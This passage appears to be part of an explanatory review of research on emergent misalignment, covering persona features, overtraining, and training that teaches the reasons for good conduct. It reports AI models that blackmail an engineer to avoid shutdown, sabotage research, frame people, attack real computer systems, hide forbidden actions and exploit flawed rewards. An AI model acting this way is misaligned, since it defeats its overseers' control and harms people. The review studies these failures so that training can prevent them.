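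The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder they had trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning corresponds to a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

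Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of the reasoning models trained this way produced reasoning that mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful data about medicine, law and security made 17–35% of answers misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers. In the largest model, strengthening one feature raised the rate to 62%. They chose which features to test partly by what the features meant, and features picked at random had almost no effect.

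To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. Many were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Villainous content alone is therefore not enough, and the effect may also depend on the question-and-answer form, in which the assistant gives the bad answer, or on something about model-written text.

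### Overtraining, erosion and odd tastes

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training just before alignment fell significantly kept 93% of the task learning on average.

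This is good news for anyone fine-tuning a model, but it does not explain why further training on code should affect answers about violence. When one prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Early stopping may also leave some of the problem. Under adversarial prompts, one of the two consistently affected models behaved much like its fully trained version even when researchers had stopped its training early.

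The apparent size threshold depends on the data. All of Vetter's models had 27 billion parameters or fewer. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier results in which a model with 32 billion parameters showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice, possibly because recognizing a hidden security flaw as a betrayal takes more knowledge than recognizing dangerous medical advice. The rate varies less among kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for medical advice, 27.3% for sports advice and 34.5% for financial advice.

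*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival account, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, which supports this account. But Wang's team got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole cause. The two accounts are compatible. In Vetter's models, fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for refusal and for the assistant's identity, and reversing either change could reduce misalignment.

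The idea that models infer malice has more trouble explaining what happens with harmless but unpopular tastes. Tan's team trained models to state preferences such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also gave some misaligned answers. The researchers suggest that the model "perceives" bad intent even in these preferences. It may instead associate odd tastes with a character unlike the usual assistant. Nobody who collected such answers would have intended either association. Like the models that mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout, these models may have drawn on an association that did not fit.

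### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

If bad conduct can spread from training to new situations because of what it implies about character, good conduct might spread the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly on the company's older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where it could use software tools to do harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These tests measure what a model does while pursuing an assigned goal, whereas most evidence on emergent misalignment comes from models' answers to questions.

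The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the tests, using about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. They then generated better examples by instructing the model to take ethics seriously, and removed the instruction before training. In these examples, the assistant explained why the tempting action was wrong. In a third approach, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

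| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it generalized better. On a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like cases did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

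The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

Documents can also change a model's expectations about how an AI behaves. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that their older models treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way AIs do in science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. None of this material was about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

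Some improvements don't fit an explanation based on meaning. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety training. The tools were no use for the tasks, but the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. The added material contained nothing about good character, so the model may simply have learned that its usual standards also apply when tools are available.

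### Where the good lessons stop

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on all its production models since Opus 4.5, so training that produced good results on fictional dilemmas had not been enough to prevent serious misconduct.

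Kutasov's team warned that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. They also found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. A model can evidently learn what a good character would do without taking on that character.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more direct failure. Midtraining means training on documents before the final stages that turn a model into an assistant. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

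This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the benefit of its documents lasts. The conflict may be partly due to the type of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's test used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents taught, while training in reasoning may do little to reinforce it. The companies also used different models and documents, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

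Benign training can also generalize narrowly when it follows bad training. Wang's team used 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused, as measured by their usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 benign examples and still found misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted as Python code. The rate was only 0.41%, but it was about ten times the rate without that format.

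### Predicting a lesson before training

The researchers' own accounts suggest that they did not foresee many of these results. Wang and colleagues call emergent misalignment surprising because the natural descriptions of the task (writing insecure code) and the effect (being generally evil) are so different. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that thousands of examples of good behaviour helped so little and that unused tools helped at all. Remarks made after the results are weak evidence of what people would have predicted beforehand.

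In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models instead of people to predict whether fine-tuning would increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. The forecasters saw a sample of the training data and a description of the model being fine-tuned. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, which is about chance.

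A more structured method reached 69.7% accuracy. An AI model read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards bad conduct. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common each fault was and how the model being trained had behaved beforehand. The formula relied mostly on the breadth rating, so what a dataset implies about conduct in general helps with prediction. However, the method still got about three cases in ten wrong, and the outcomes came from multiple-choice tests.

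*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different training schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well without becoming as broadly misaligned, but found no strong example. The model's inductive bias seems to have favoured a broader lesson, even though the training data also allowed a narrower one.

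The semantic prior favours the intended goal when the training data imply the character the designer wants. It works against a designer who wants flawed code only for testing security software, because the model may generalize to malice. That would fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, since the feedback was correct. If the flaws got into the data by mistake, the feedback was wrong, and the same broad generalization spreads the designer's error to other subjects.

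People can make sense of many of these outcomes afterwards because they share the associations involved. A saboteur who also gives cruel advice is a familiar character, unlike a mouse that looks for one colour channel. But people could just as easily tell a plausible story in which a model learns to write bad code and nothing else changes. A designer who needs such code can at least include the legitimate reason in the training requests, then test the model on unrelated questions worded like those requests. Dubiński's team found that questions worded this way revealed misalignment that ordinary questions had not.
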